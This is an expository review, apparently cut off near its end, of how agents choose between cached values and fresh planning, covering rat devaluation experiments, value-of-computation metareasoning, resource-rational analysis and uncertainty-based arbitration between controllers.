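# Resource-rational choice between cached values and fresh planning

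## Cached values, planning and the choice between them

An agent can choose between options by using what it learned earlier about how well each one turns out, or by working out afresh what each would lead to. Psychologists, neuroscientists, computer scientists and economists have all studied these two ways of choosing, often under different names. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, illustrate them with the journey home from work. A commuter who has taken one route many times can follow it with almost no thought. If someone at home has asked for toilet paper, the commuter does better to plan a new route past the shop, though planning takes more time and attention than following the habit.

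An agent with limited time, memory and computing power can reuse a stored value or plan afresh. Resource-rational theories, which look for the best use of that limited capacity, address when the agent should do each and how an observer can tell which one a given person, animal or AI system is doing. Their answers also bear on an argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The argument is that limited compute must push capable agents to store the value of means such as resources or access instead of deriving it from their ends each time.

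### States, actions and values

Most of the theories take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to choose actions that bring reward. Dolan and Dayan (2013) set out the basic terms in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. A state is the situation the agent is in, and an action is something it can do there. Actions lead to new states, sometimes only with some probability. A reward is the immediate worth of a state, and is negative for a punishment. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and the agent's problem is to find one that brings the most reward in the long run.

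A state's value differs from its reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a state may give no reward now and still have a high value because it usually leads to states with high rewards. The most useful quantity for choosing an action is the action value, written Q(s, a). *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) defines it as the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. (Many versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1; the example below leaves it out.) An agent that has the action values for its current state can take the action with the highest one, but getting those values is hard.

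*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) showed two ways of getting the values of actions in a standard laboratory task. A hungry rat presses a lever, which drops a food pellet into a recess called the magazine, and then enters the magazine to collect it. The task's four states are the start, food delivered, food obtained and no reward. Only pressing and then entering leads to food obtained, which has a reward of 1. A rat that enters the magazine first, or presses again when the food is already there, gets nothing.

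One way is trial and error. The agent keeps a number for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + best Q in the next state − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things look one step later than the old number predicted. Suppose α is 0.5 and all the numbers start at 0. On the first trial the rat presses the lever, receives nothing yet, and arrives in a state whose best action also has a value of 0, so the number for pressing stays at 0. It then enters the magazine and eats, and the number for entering becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the second trial the press leads to a state that now has a value of 0.5, so the number for pressing rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.25. The effect of the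 reward moves back one step per trial, and after enough trials both numbers come close to 1.

These numbers are cached values. They don't record that the reward was a pellet, or even that pressing comes before eating. Choosing actions based on them is called model-free control, because the agent doesn't use a model of what its actions lead to.

The other way is fresh planning, or model-based control. The agent learns which state each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and computes action values only when it has to choose. It starts from the present state, considers the states each action could lead to, does the same from each of those states, and then works back from the worth of the outcomes to the value of each first action. Computer scientists call this tree search. If the lever delivers food nine times in ten, and food is worth 1 and no food is worth 0, pressing has a value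 of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

### The devaluation test

The two controllers favor the same actions until something changes. Suppose that after training the food becomes worthless to the rat. A planner replaces the 1 at the end of the branch with 0, so at the next choice it computes the value of pressing as 0.9 × 0 = 0. The cached value of pressing is still close to 1. The rat may know that the food is bad and refuse it when offered, but as Daw and colleagues point out, this knowledge does not change the cached value of pressing until the rat has pressed and encountered the bad food again. Even then the correction is slow. Under the rule above, with both cached values starting at 1, the first disappointing trial lowers only the value of entering the magazine. The value of pressing drops to 0.75 on the second trial and 0.5 on the third.

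Psychologists had built a test on this difference long before. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early version by Adams and Dickinson from 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind for free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until they would no longer touch it. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food, a condition psychologists call extinction. This matters because if pellets had arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile, and a cached value would have fallen too. Rats that had been put off the food they earned pressed less than rats that had been put off the free food. The second group served as a control,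 since illness alone would have affected both groups.

The classic finding came a year later, when Adams (1982) gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the food, as reported by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*. The moderately trained rats then pressed less, but the overtrained rats pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual, and Daw and colleagues identified the two with planning and caching. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* lists replications in animals and people, but attempts to produce the effect in people have often failed, including the five reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

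Overtrained rats still have the ability to plan. Temporarily switching off the infralimbic cortex, a small region at the front of the rat brain, makes them sensitive to devaluation again. Damage to the neighbouring prelimbic cortex makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Daw and colleagues took such results as evidence that each controller can stand in for the other, so something must determine which one acts.

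Later experiments suggest that whether devaluation reduces pressing depends on how the food is earned as well as on the amount of training. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food, so faster pressing brings more food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed, so pressing faster than a certain rate brings no more food. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues matched the two schedules for the chance that a press would produce food, and found that devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. Perez and Dickinson propose that an animal learns what its action achieves from how the rate of food changes with the rate of pressing, and that interval schedules weaken this relationship.

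A choice between two actions with different outcomes also keeps behaviour goal-directed, even after long training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly icons on a screen to see cartoon clips. After the children had seen about ten clips from each of two cartoons, the experimenters repeated one cartoon until it lost its appeal. Children who had trained with both icons side by side then favoured the icon for the other cartoon. Children who had trained with one icon at a time showed no such preference, even though they had had only about twenty training trials, so insensitivity to devaluation can evidently appear without overtraining.

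How much food animals earn, and how quickly, also affects whether they form habits. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, gave rats 15 sessions with two levers that appeared in turn. Devaluation changed the rats' behavior when food became available every 90 seconds on average, but not when it became available every 15 seconds. The rats on the faster schedule had also eaten far more of the food, so a second experiment had the rats on the slower schedule eat more in total. Devaluation then changed the behavior of both groups. In these two experiments, habits formed only when rats earned many rewards at a high rate.

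The same animal can be habitual in one action and goal-directed in another. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* reports that, after long training, lever pressing in mice was no longer sensitive to devaluation, while checking the magazine and licking still were. A claim that an animal is habitual should therefore specify the action and the training.

### What an agent can store

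When an animal keeps pressing a lever for food that has become worthless, it is reusing something, but the test does not show that it is reusing a value. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point to an older idea of habit as a direct link from a situation to an action, which strengthens each time the action occurs, regardless of the outcome. Such a habit contains no estimate of reward. Planned actions strengthen it too, so an animal that keeps choosing the lever through planning will eventually form a habit of pressing it. *Habits without values* presents a computational model of this kind in which repetition alone produces the insensitivity to devaluation.

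Evidence from people supports the idea. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often participants made a response separately from how much reward it earned. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and this kind of habit was little related to value-based measures of habit. The difference matters because an agent can compare a cached value with the value of a new option, but can't make that comparison with a value-free habit.

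An agent can also store the result of an inference, such as "the lever delivers food" or "the road past the shop takes ten minutes longer". Reusing such a conclusion saves work but does not settle how much the agent should value the outcome. A rat that combines the stored fact about the lever with the present worth of the food will stop pressing as soon as the food turns bad, so passing the devaluation test does not show that an agent computed everything afresh. Stored facts go out of date when the world changes, for instance when the road closes, while a cached value also goes out of date when the worth of the outcome changes.

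Terminal value is the worth something has for its own sake, and instrumental value is the worth it has because it leads to something else of value. In the model of the rat's task, eating the pellet has terminal value because the model assigns the reward to it directly. A biologist would call food a means to survival, so what counts as terminal depends on where the model places the reward. The delivered pellet waiting in the magazine is a subgoal, an intermediate state that the rat seeks in order to eat. Its value is instrumental, as is the value of pressing the lever. Caching stores the size of an instrumental value but not the reason for it.

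A cached instrumental value can look very much like a terminal one. Daw and colleagues cite evidence that animals will learn a new response to get a signal that used to accompany food, even after the food has lost its value. Repetition cannot explain a response the animal has never made before, so the signal itself probably had a cached value. This is still different from valuing the signal for its own sake. If the signal keeps leading to nothing good, prediction errors will lower its cached value, but they would not change a terminal value, which involves no prediction to correct.

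### What each method costs

Planning takes a lot of computation because the number of possible paths grows quickly with the depth of the search tree. A search two steps deep with two actions in each state has four paths to examine, while a search six steps deep with ten actions has a million. Dolan and Dayan note that the demands on processing and working memory soon become unrealistic as the tree deepens. An agent can skip some branches, but then its answer may be wrong. Daw and colleagues modelled this error as noise that accumulates with every step of search, which is a reasonable assumption for any planner that has to approximate.

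Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, but learning it takes more experience. Information about a reward has to spread back through the stored values, as it did from the magazine to the lever, while a planner can immediately use a single new observation in every choice it affects. In Daw and colleagues' simulations, the planner's estimates were therefore more certain early in training, even though both systems started out equally uncertain. Cached values are slow to adjust to change for the same reason. Kool and colleagues observe that when a road closes, a planner alters one part of its map, but an agent with cached values has to relearn them through experience.

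Few agents need to choose only one method. A planner can search a few steps ahead and use cached values in place of the branches it leaves unexplored. It can also plan in spare moments and store the results, so that later choices can reuse the same computation. Computer scientists call this amortization. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes planning at the moment of decision from planning in the background. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses whichever controller is less uncertain. They noted that an agent could make the same comparison at every branch of the tree, searching further only where a more accurate value is likely to be worth the extra time.

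## Working out what one more computation is worth

An agent has to judge the value of further search before running it, so that it searches only where a better estimate is worth the time. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. It builds on an older result about the value of evidence.

### From free evidence to costly thought

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never expects to lose by looking at free information before it chooses. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent that chooses now takes the act with the highest expected utility on its present beliefs, while one that runs an experiment first can take whichever act is best given the result. The second agent can't expect to do worse, because it could ignore the result and take the act it would have taken anyway. It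 expects to do better if some possible result would make another act better; otherwise the experiment is worth nothing. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the proof in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner from 1931.

The theorem assumes that the experiment doesn't change the options. Skyrms's counterexample is from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello makes sure a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. The theorem also assumes that the agent expects to learn from the result and act on it sensibly. A computation can count as a kind of experiment, even though it brings in no outside evidence. Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for an agent that only thinks, provided the agent's present probabilities equal the average of those it expects to have afterwards.

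Unlike Good's experiment, a computation takes time, so it is never quite free. Good later proposed a standard of rationality that allows for this, which Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a definition that an agent could apply to each step of its reasoning. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the action finally chosen, minus the cost of computing. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, write this value as VOC(c, b), where c is the computation and b is the agent's current beliefs. It also includes the benefits and costs of any further computations that would be worth running afterwards. Stopping has a value of 0, so the agent keeps running the computation with the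 highest value until none is above 0, and then acts.

### Why a computation that cannot change the choice is worthless

Suppose a game-playing program rates its best move at 10 points and another move at 8. If searching the second move more deeply would change its estimate to 7 or 9 with equal probability, the program would play the first move either way, so the search would gain nothing and waste computation. If the new estimate would instead be 4 or 12, the program would switch half the time and gain 2 points when it did, so the search is worth 1 point on average, before subtracting for the computation it uses. Searching the best move can also help by revealing that it is worse than estimated. If its estimate would change to 5 or 15 with equal probability, the program would switch to the 8-point move half the time and gain 3 points when it did, so the search is worth 1.5 points on average.

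For a move that is not currently the best, the general formula appears in Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, a paper that dates from 1990:

expected gain = ∫ p(x) (x − α) dx, taken over all x above α

Here α is the value of the current best move and p(x) is the probability density of the other move's new estimate. Estimates below α add nothing, since the program would still choose the current best move.

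In a game, this makes much of the search tree irrelevant. Suppose the program finds a reply that cuts the value of the second move to 3. The opponent will choose whichever reply is worst for the program, so examining other replies can only lower the value further and cannot bring the move above 10. Russell built these tests into a program for the board game Othello, which kept running the computation with the highest net value until none was positive. Its opponent used alpha-beta search, the standard method, with the same way of scoring positions. When the opponent searched to depth 2, each side won eight games, but Russell's program examined about 9,300 positions and its opponent about 44,900. Against a depth-6 search, Russell's program won six games out of eight while examining about a sixtieth as many positions. These are too few games to compare playing strength closely.

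Likewise, however inaccurate an agent's cached values are, planning is worthwhile only if it might lead the agent to choose a different action from the one those values favour.

### Thinking as a decision process

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, put the whole problem into the vocabulary of states, actions and rewards. In their metalevel decision process, a state is what the agent believes given the results of its computations so far. The actions are the computations it could run, plus "stop". Each computation has a price c and moves the agent to a new belief. Stopping ends the process and pays the expected utility of whichever option then looks best. If N is the number of computations the agent runs, it should maximise

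expected value of [the best-looking option when it stops − c × N]

One of their models has only two options, so we can work out an example by hand. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0.70, and a risky option gives 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can run simulated trials of the risky option before choosing. After s successes in n trials, its estimate of the success rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

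With no trials, the estimate is 1/2, so the agent prefers the safe option. One success would raise the estimate to 2/3 (0.667), still below the safe option's 0.70, and one failure would lower it to 1/3. The agent takes the safe option in both cases, so a single trial is worth 0 even before any deduction for running it, and an agent that looks only one step ahead never runs one.

Now suppose the agent runs a second trial only if the first succeeds. Two successes raise the estimate to 3/4, and the agent switches to the risky option for an expected gain of 0.05. The probability of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, because the first success makes the second more likely. The plan's expected gain is therefore 1/3 × 0.05 = 0.0167. It uses 1.5 trials on average, since the agent stops after the first trial half the time. The plan is therefore worthwhile if each trial lowers the agent's utility by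 less than 0.0167/1.5, or about 0.011.

A third trial after two successes improves on this. The estimate rises to 0.8 if the trial succeeds and drops to 0.6 if it fails, in which case the agent goes back to the safe option. This plan has an expected gain of 0.025 and uses 1.83 trials on average, so it is worthwhile when each trial reduces the agent's reward by less than 0.0136. Longer plans do not raise that limit.

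Simulation can gain no more on average than the value of perfect information, which is the expected gain from learning an option's true value before choosing. If the agent could learn the exact success rate, it would take the risky option only when the rate was above 0.70, and would gain 0.045 on average. Hay and colleagues proved that an optimal agent runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. With a penalty of 0.01 per trial, an optimal agent runs at most 4.5 trials on average.

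The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give a case where one option is known to succeed half the time and the other succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time. If each trial reduces the agent's payoff only slightly, the agent should continue until successes and failures differ by two. The counts may stay close for a long time, and the total reduction can exceed what the decision was worth. Continuing is still optimal, because whenever the counts are equal again, the agent faces the same decision as at the start, and the earlier reductions don't affect it.

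The value of a computation also depends on the other options available. In another of their examples, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third option has a known value. Looking up the true value of A or B reduces the agent's total reward by 0.2. When the known option is worth little, the agent should look up A first, since B is the current favourite and only A is likely to displace it. When the known option is worth 0.9, the agent should look up B first, because it can take the known option if B turns out to be worth only 0.25. An agent therefore can't store a fixed value for examining each option.

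Search programs often choose their simulations with rules designed for bandit problems, in which a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them. The gambler loses money on a bad machine, but simulating a bad option takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit rules therefore avoid unpromising options too much, and they contain no rule for stopping. Hay and colleagues modified a program that used a bandit rule to play Go on a 9×9 board. The modified program chose which of its possible next moves to simulate by the estimated value of each simulation, stopped when that value fell too low, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the original. The advantage was smaller when the number of simulations per move was very small or very large.

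### Approximations and their errors

Finding the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision, so practical methods approximate it. The simplest is the myopic policy, which values each computation as if it were the last. In the worked example, it always stops before the first trial, even when the three-trial plan would be worthwhile. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy runs a computation, the optimal policy would run one too, so the myopic policy may stop too early but never too late. It is optimal if each computation improves the decision less than the one before. It fails when it takes several results together to change the choice.

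Callaway and colleagues describe a more practical case, in which an emergency manager decides which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20. The manager starts with a 10% probability of serious damage to each city, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. One simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the probability to 5% and the expected cost to 1, the same as the cost of evacuating. A second such result lowers the expected cost to 0.67, which makes not evacuating the better choice. The myopic value of the first simulation is therefore 0, although two simulations have an 85.5% chance of making evacuation unnecessary.

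Even so, looking one step ahead can work well. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but their Othello program relied on it and soundly beat alpha-beta search. The weakness is clearer when the agent has many options and the penalty for computing is small. In a test with 25 options, Hay and colleagues found that the myopic policy soon reached a point where no single trial could change its choice, so reducing the penalty per trial no longer improved its results.

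Their alternative, the blinkered policy, considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. It solves the worked example exactly, because only one option there is uncertain. It can fail when the agent must examine two options before its choice would change. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and B is equally likely to be worth 1 or 5. The averages are 6 and 3, so the agent prefers A. If it examines only A and finds 4, it still prefers A to B's average of 3. If it examines only B and finds 5, it still prefers A's average of 6. It switches only if it finds both 4 and 5, for a gain of 1. The blinkered policy therefore gives both computations a value of 0, although examining A, and then B if A turns out to be 4, is worthwhile whenever each computation reduces the final payoff by less than 0.167.

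The blinkered policy also requires each computation to inform the estimated value of only one option. Planning violates this condition because a future state can lie on many paths, and learning its value changes the estimates for all of them.

Callaway and colleagues learn an estimate of the value of computation instead of solving the problem exactly. Before costs, that value should lie between the myopic value and the value of perfect information, which are 0 and 0.045 in the worked example. The three-trial plan there gains 0.025. Their method takes a weighted average of these two bounds and the value of perfect information about only the unknowns that the computation bears on, then subtracts a weighted cost. It learns the weights by trying different ones on many practice problems.

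How much weight each of the two bounds should get depends on the penalty per computation. In a task where the agent decided when to stop gathering evidence, Callaway and colleagues fitted the exact value of computation to the bounds. At a penalty of 0.001, the weights were 0.76 for perfect information and 0.46 for the myopic value. At 0.1, they were 0 and 1. This makes sense because a low penalty lets an agent run many computations and come close to perfect information, while an agent that can justify only one computation gets the myopic value.

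Callaway and colleagues then compared the methods on two harder problems: choosing among two to five options with unknown success rates, and planning a route through a branching tree. The scores below are average rewards minus a penalty for computation, and the planning scores are per step. They had to adapt the blinkered policy for the trees, and could compute the optimum only for the smallest trees.

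| Method | Choosing among options | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.6596 | small trees only |
| Blinkered | 0.6559 | 0.368 |
| Learned mixture | 0.6535 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always compute to the limit | 0.20 | −1.74 |

Computing as much as possible did far worse than stopping too early, at least averaged over the penalties for computation in these tests. The learned mixture was close to optimal, but in the stopping task it fell about 5% behind when the penalty was smallest, which was its largest shortfall there. Calculating the value of perfect information exactly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, and the method assumes that the agent has an exact model of what its own computations do. Metareasoning also takes time, though in the tornado problem it took milliseconds, while each weather simulation took at least 15 minutes.

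### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists use the same trade-off to explain how people think. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out this approach, called resource-rational analysis, in 2020. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) summarise its central idea as maximising expected utility minus the cost of computation. An analyst specifies the task, the computations a person could run and the resources each would use, then works out the best way to use those computations and compares it with what people do. People need not weigh the trade-off consciously, since a habit or rule of thumb that leads to roughly the same behaviour fits the theory equally well.

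An analyst can look for the best computations in a single decision or for the best program across all the decisions an agent will face. Russell and Subramanian favour the second, which they call bounded optimality. Caching a value takes effort and memory now and saves computation only later, so an analysis of a single decision could never justify it.

A common and serious objection is that resource-rational analysis can't be proved wrong, because an analyst can find a cost to fit any behaviour. In the worked example, if a person takes the safe option without running a trial, the analyst can infer that a trial costs that person more than 0.0136. If the person runs several trials, the analyst can infer a lower cost. Neither inference tests the analysis, because the cost comes from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

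But some behaviour is not optimal at any positive cost per trial. A person who always runs exactly one trial and then takes the safe option gains nothing from the trial, because its result could never change the choice. A cost inferred in one situation can also be tested in others. If both options pay ten times as much, the highest cost at which a trial is worth running also rises tenfold, to 0.136. Someone whose trials cost 0.05 each should run none at the original stakes but start running them at the higher ones. If that person still runs none, the explanation is wrong.

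The analyst could still make the explanation fit by changing something other than the cost, for example by supposing that the person began with different beliefs about the risky option or enjoys running trials. So the answer to the objection works only if the analyst settles the beliefs, the available computations and the cost before looking at the behaviour being explained. Analysts often do not do this. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, note that most earlier studies assumed a cost of computation, whereas they measured the cost of time in games played against the clock.

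Recent work on language models shows what can go wrong without such a measurement. Hu, Roshan and Varma asked models which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. With few variables, the models mostly checked the possible pairs one by one. With more, they tended to go through the evidence and eliminate pairs that didn't fit. They eliminated less often when the rule was "exactly one of the two", or its opposite, because each piece of evidence then ruled out fewer pairs. Hu, Roshan and Varma conclude that the models were weighing the benefits of elimination against the computational effort it required. But they did not measure that effort separately, so if the models had kept eliminating, they could have explained that too by assuming it required less effort.

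Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. On the same visual puzzles, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while the models wrote more when they failed. Wang proposes a resource-rational account that attributes the two patterns to differences in the expected benefit of further work and the value placed on progress. Because the account can fit opposite results, testing it would require measuring that expected benefit and value separately from how long each attempt lasts.

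## Choosing the controller whose estimate is less uncertain

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed that an animal runs both a planning controller and a caching controller and, for each action, uses the value from whichever is less uncertain. In their view, a brain would have both because each is more accurate in some circumstances. Their account does not include a cost of computation.

### Two estimates, each with a variance

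In the model of the lever-pressing task, the reward is either 1 or 0, so an action's value is the probability that food eventually follows it. Each controller keeps a probability distribution over that value. The mean of the distribution is the controller's estimate, and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, measures its uncertainty. For each action, the model uses the estimate from the controller with the smaller variance, even if the other controller's estimate is higher. It then picks an action at random, with each action's probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the estimate used for that action. A larger β makes the action with the highest Q more likely.

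Uncertainty in a controller's estimate is different from risk. If a lever pays out half the time and a controller has learned this exactly, its estimate of 0.5 has no variance, even though the outcome of each press is still random.

Part of the variance arises because both controllers start without information about what the actions do and have only a limited number of noisy trials to learn from. Both also allow for the task changing without warning, so they give old observations less and less weight. Their estimates therefore depend only on fairly recent trials, and the variance levels off above zero however long training lasts.

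This affects cached values more because new information takes several trials to reach them. The planner has its own source of variance because the model adds noise at each step of search, while looking up a cached value adds almost none.

Simon and Daw, in *Environmental statistics and the trade-off between model-based and TD learning in humans*, calculated how much change in the task favours planning. In their example, an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the average reward in each state drifts over time. A planner follows the two rewards separately and averages them. A cache receives sometimes one reward and sometimes the other, so it has to treat the difference between them as noise. The lowest variance each can reach is

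planner: ½ × [σ² + σ√(σ² + 4ε²)]

cache: ½ × [σ² + σ√(σ² + 4ε² + d²)]

where σ is the typical drift in the action's value from one trial to the next, ε is the noise in each reward and d is the difference between the two average rewards. If σ and ε are both 0.1 and d is 1, the variances are 0.016 for the planner and 0.056 for the cache. If ε rises to 1, they are 0.105 and 0.117, so the planner's lead almost disappears. If nothing drifts, both are zero, and with enough trials the cache is as accurate as the planner. This calculation leaves out search noise, so the planner never does worse than the cache.

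### What the simulations found

Daw and colleagues simulated the lever-pressing task 250 times. Early in training, the planner's estimates for both actions were less uncertain than the cache's. The variances then fell and levelled off. Evaluating magazine entry takes one step of search, and the planner's estimate for it remained less uncertain to the end. Evaluating a lever press takes two steps, and the noise from the extra step eventually left the cache's estimate less uncertain. So after long training, devaluing the food still made the simulated rats less likely to enter the magazine, but no longer made them less likely to press the lever.

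They also simulated a task in which pressing a lever produced one food and pulling a chain produced another. This spread the rat's experience over more states and actions, so fewer recent trials were relevant to each value. The shortage of data increased the cache's uncertainty more than the planner's, and the planner's estimate remained less uncertain, as it had been early in training, even for the lever press. This fits the finding that rats with a choice between two actions and two outcomes stay goal-directed after long training.

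The evidence for magazine entry is weaker. In the main experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions, though the later results from mice agree with it. The model has a harder time explaining why children who trained with one cartoon icon at a time were insensitive to devaluation. Touching an icon is one step from the reward, and the children had only twenty training trials, so according to the model the planner should have been in control.

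The model also offers a new explanation for why, in some experiments, rats work less for a devalued food only if they have already tasted it in its devalued state. The usual explanation is that the planner has to learn the food's new value from the taste. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the food makes the planner's estimate less uncertain, so that the planner controls behavior instead of the cache. If they are right, rats whose caching system no longer works should work less for the devalued food even without tasting it.

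### Why caching wins in this model

Suppose, for illustration, that the cached values of both actions have a variance of 0.010, and the planner's estimates have a variance of 0.006 plus 0.003 for each step of search. Entering the magazine is one step away from the food, so the planner's variance is 0.009 and the rat uses the planned value. Pressing the lever is two steps away, so the planner's variance is 0.012 and the rat uses the cached value.

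Now suppose that looking up a cached value takes a millisecond and planning takes ten seconds. The rat still plans at the magazine, spending ten seconds to reduce the variance from 0.010 to 0.009. If planning took no time, the rat would still use the cached value for the lever, because 0.010 is less than 0.012. So the rat in this model uses a cached value only when it is more accurate, regardless of how much time it would save.

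Limited computing power still matters because it causes the search noise. A planner that searched the whole tree exactly would have a variance of 0.006 at any depth and would always have control. Halving the noise to 0.0015 per step would lower the planner's variance for the lever press to 0.009, which is enough to give it control there. Daw and colleagues therefore say that the true reason their theory has two controllers is that exact planning is intractable.

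They also mention a softer rule, which averages the two estimates and gives more weight to the more certain one. If the estimates are weighted by the inverses of their variances, the planner's weight in the example is 53% at the magazine and 45% at the lever. If the food then becomes worthless, the planned values drop to 0 while the cached values stay at 1, and the averages are 0.47 for the magazine and 0.55 for the lever. An animal that follows this rule would therefore be partly sensitive to devaluation in both actions.

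### Judging reliability by past errors

Keeping full probability distributions takes a brain a lot of work. In *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning* (2014), Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty tested a simpler version of the idea in people. Their model estimates each system's reliability from its recent prediction errors and gives more control to the more reliable one.

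Ding sets out the equations in a Caltech thesis. For cached values, the model keeps a running average of the size of the reward prediction errors, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. Reliability is

(largest error so far − average error) / largest error so far

so an average error of 0.2 and a largest error of 1 give a reliability of 0.8. The planner's errors concern states instead of rewards. A state prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the planner had given to the state that actually followed. The model counts how many of these errors are close to zero, and its formula for the planner's reliability simplifies to

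(1 + number of errors close to zero) / (2 + total number of errors)

With eight such errors out of ten, this is 9/12, or 0.75.

Participants in the experiment made two left-or-right choices to move through rooms on a screen, and collected the red, yellow or blue coins in the last room. In *Researchers ID a brain mechanism that weighs decisions*, Fesenmaier (2014) reports that participants learned at the start of each round which coins they could exchange for money. Sometimes only one colour counted, and the colour could change, which made cached values unreliable. At other times all the coins counted. The experimenters also varied how predictably a choice led to a particular room. In some periods, a choice led to its more likely room 90% of the time, and in others it led to either of two rooms with equal probability.

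People's choices looked more like planning when only one colour counted and when the rooms were predictable. Of the models Lee and colleagues compared, the one that gave control to the more reliable system fitted the choices best. Brain scans linked the comparison of reliability to two areas at the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex. The connection between these areas and the posterior putamen, a deeper region involved in habits, changed depending on which system was more reliable. Lee and colleagues found no such change in connections to regions involved in planning. John O'Doherty, who led the study, suggested that habit may be the default and that the prefrontal areas hold it back when planning is more reliable, but said this still needed testing.

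Later work supports parts of this picture. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports that brain scans of 28 people showed activity related to both kinds of error, in different regions. *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* adds causal evidence from an experiment that passed a weak current through the scalp over a left prefrontal region that earlier work had linked to reliability. Excitatory and inhibitory stimulation shifted control between planning and caching in opposite directions.

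However, prediction errors don't measure quite the same thing as variance. A planner that knows a choice leads to either of two rooms with equal probability still has an error of 0.5 every time. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, its average error is 0.18. In both cases, the planner may know the probabilities exactly, so it need not be uncertain in Daw and colleagues' sense. The finding that people planned less when the rooms were unpredictable therefore supports Lee and colleagues' measure of reliability more directly than it supports the original rule. People may also have planned less because there is less to gain from planning when its results are so random.

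### Drifting rewards and monkeys with amygdala lesions

Simon and Daw tested the effects of drift and noise more directly. Participants made 500 choices between pairs of coloured squares on a rotating disc. Each choice earned up to five coins and usually led to a particular next pair. A cache would learn from the reward that came next on the last visit, while a planner would use the latest reward from the pair that the choice usually led to. Simon and Daw measured how much each reward affected whether people repeated their last choice, and found that both had an effect among the 50 people they analysed. People whose rewards drifted more relied less on cached learning, and those whose rewards were noisier planned less.

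Both results match the direction the calculation predicts, but the second does not quite follow from the rule. More noise shrinks the planner's advantage without reversing it, so an agent that always chose the controller with the smaller variance would keep planning unless search noise made the planner's variance larger. An agent that weighed the size of the advantage against the effort of planning would plan less as noise increased. Simon and Daw argue that the choice ultimately depends on how much more reward planning brings.

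Research on monkeys suggests that the brain also uses reliability to choose between other kinds of learning. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (Woo, Costa and colleagues, 2025) analysed monkeys' choices between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. In each block of 80 trials, either one picture or one side was more likely to bring a reward. The monkeys had no cue to which kind of block they were in, and the better and worse options swapped partway through each block. Some monkeys had amygdala lesions, some had ventral striatum lesions, and the rest had neither.

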